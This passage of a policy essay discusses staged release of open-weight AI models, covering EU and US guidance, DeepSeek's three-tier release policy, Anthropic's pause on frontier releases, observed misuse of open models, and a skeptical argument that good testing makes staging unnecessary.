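Approved holders are also a poor sample of future users, because the developer picked them for being trustworthy. They can imitate an attacker, but they may not think of a new fraud or spend months perfecting it. An API attracts all kinds of people but does not let them change the model freely. A developer could combine the two by having a few testers strip the safeguards while ordinary customers used the hosted version. Such a trial might take three months and would probably teach the developer more than OpenAI learned in nine.

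### What official rules and guidance say

The European Union comes closest to asking for staged weights. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 5.1, in the part that covers the most advanced models, gives "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure. A developer might limit an API to vetted users, widen access as monitoring allows, or start by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The quotations are from Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the final text.

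The code lists holding back weights as a safety measure but does not require it. Developers who sign have to take appropriate measures, but they can choose others from the list, such as filtering the training data or training the model to refuse some requests.

The code is also voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list, so the code binds few of the companies that have published the strongest open weights. Companies that do not sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

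The European Commission's power to enforce these rules, including by ordering recalls, was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. To prevent harm from an open-weight model, regulators have to act before its developer publishes the weights, so the word "initially" in Measure 5.1 matters more than it may seem to.

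The Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations did not mention staging, but *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends staged releases and restricted access for frontier models until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Tim Boucher, a blogger, consulted the guidance's website about a frontier model that he wanted to make open. The advice was to start with restricted access and gain confidence in managing the risks before considering open availability, which he took as a fancy way of saying "don't do that".

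The Partnership on AI defines a frontier model as one that goes significantly beyond the current state of the art. An open-weight model that only matched closed models already on sale would probably not qualify, even if it were much better than anything people could download.

The American review considered requiring staged release by law. Under this option, described in NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, developers would widen access gradually while they evaluated the effects. NTIA thought that restricting weights might keep dangerous tools from attackers, but could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and drive investment abroad. The risks would also remain if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA concluded in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not restrict open weights, though it advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option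 of acting later.

By 2026, American policy on open weights focused largely on China. Zhou reports that in October the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and was responding with procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives. These measures affect who uses Chinese models, but none of them involves delaying the release of weights. More American open models would also add to the competition that discourages developers from waiting.

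The Chinese government has more influence over the practice, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open weights. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that the government was considering controls on weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts were warning it might soon change its rules as Chinese models approached the frontier. Also in July, Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

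### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is more specific than any of this official guidance. The company now approves a model separately for its hosted service and for download. It compares the new model with the best open-weight model and leading closed models on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

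| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Its standard safety procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | An analysis of whether the model crosses any red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
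| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek also tests every model without its external filters before publishing the weights. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove dangerous abilities, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026).

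The tiers put most of the burden on whoever would publish the strongest open model first, which is reasonable because that release adds most to what attackers can do. But a model's tier also depends on what rivals release. If DeepSeek has an L2 model and another company publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and the extra conditions no longer apply, even though the model hasn't changed. DeepSeek would then have little reason to finish a phased rollout, much as OpenAI had little safety reason to withhold the full GPT-2 by November 2019.

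DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model passed comfortably. A developer with a policy like this may also withhold weights permanently instead of releasing them in stages. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek might keep its best models on its own servers and offer only older or less risky ones for download.

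In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report in the Chinese business press, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with profit. DeepSeek does at least separate the teams that test models from those that manage releases.

### Staged access to closed models in 2026

While open-weight developers were writing policies, closed developers were already staging access to their most dangerous models. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI gave only approved users access to models for cybersecurity work that year.

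On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed laws on risk assessment, outside testing and the speed of AI development.

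These decisions revive much of the reasoning behind GPT-2's release. A developer gives a powerful model to a small group, uses the time to prepare for misuse, and widens access when it thinks the public can cope. This preparation is more useful than it was in 2019 because software companies can fix the flaws Mythos finds before attackers learn of them, while fake news had no comparable fix.

Staged release is easier for a developer that keeps the weights. Anthropic can give 50 organisations access to a model without worrying that one of them will post it on a forum. It can also delay a wider release until its filters are good enough to protect the model. An open-weight developer could also delay release, but would benefit less, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

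Closed and open developers together may already be producing a rough staged release by accident. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so a dangerous ability usually reaches the public first in a model whose maker can monitor and restrict it. Defenders can use those months to prepare for an open-weight equivalent. But the companies that publish open weights do not see the closed companies' records and have not committed to waiting if the early signs are bad.

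### Misuse is now visible

In 2019 OpenAI had to guess whether anyone would misuse an open language model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since found attackers doing so. According to CyberScoop, the agency reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

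This removes one of the main doubts about staging, because a developer that watched for misuse today would expect to find some. It does not show that staging would have prevented these attacks, because the attackers were using models that were already public, and a developer cannot withdraw those by delaying its next one. Resold access is also a problem for API-first staging, since a company may approve one customer and end up serving another.

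Attackers' reliance on cheap open models also affects which new models are worth delaying. A slightly better open model may add little for someone who already has a good one, but one that could find serious software flaws by itself might add a great deal. Amodei argues that Mythos Preview proved that such cybersecurity risks are real, and that biological risks may soon follow. Eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, MiniMax was describing similar abilities in M4.

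### Whether good testing makes staging unnecessary

*Staged release*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about models that companies offer through an API, makes the clearest sceptical argument. It notes that few releases advance the frontier by much. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, the public is already adjusting in small steps, and dividing each step further would achieve little.

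It then lists what a careful company would do anyway. The company would run tests that bring out a model's dangerous abilities and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It would also make the model's safeguards hard to defeat and monitor users' prompts and fine-tuning data. A company that did all this well would have little left to learn from a staged release.

The post qualified its argument by saying that small advances would matter more once models "could enable catastrophic misuse", and that staging was more valuable as a backup in 2024 because no company seemed to be doing everything else very well. For the most capable models, the post tentatively suggested that companies start without fine-tuning or powerful supporting software, or give these only to users they trusted or could watch closely.

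Both parts of the sceptical argument are weaker for open weights. A model that is only slightly better than the best closed models, or no better, can still be a large advance on what people can run without supervision. If the best open model is six months behind the closed frontier and a developer publishes one that catches up, attackers gain six months of progress at once. One commenter on the post argued that releasing weights was a separate crux, and that staging should at least mean not publishing them immediately.

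Publishing the weights also removes monitoring and safeguards, half of the protections on the list. The developer then has to rely on its tests and safety margin, so an error in the tests matters much more than it would for a hosted model.

The tests are much better than they were in 2019. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, DeepSeek now promises to test its models without filters, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

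Such tests can still miss dangers, especially when outsiders have little time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. A developer could meet this requirement by giving evaluators a few days of limited access, and then publish weights that people will modify for years.

Better testing has therefore removed the need to stage most open-weight releases, including any model no more dangerous than those already available to download. Staging is still worth considering when a model is well ahead of other open models in a dangerous area and tests leave real doubt about what people could do with it. A monitored API, alongside tests by a few approved holders of the weights, would suit such a model better than publishing smaller versions first.

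Whether a developer would wait depends largely on its competitors. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse. If they and DeepSeek all became slower to publish the weights of their strongest models, each would lose less by waiting, and the Chinese government could make the delay mandatory. DeepSeek's policy will face its first real test when the company has an L2 model ready and expects a rival to publish a similar model within weeks.
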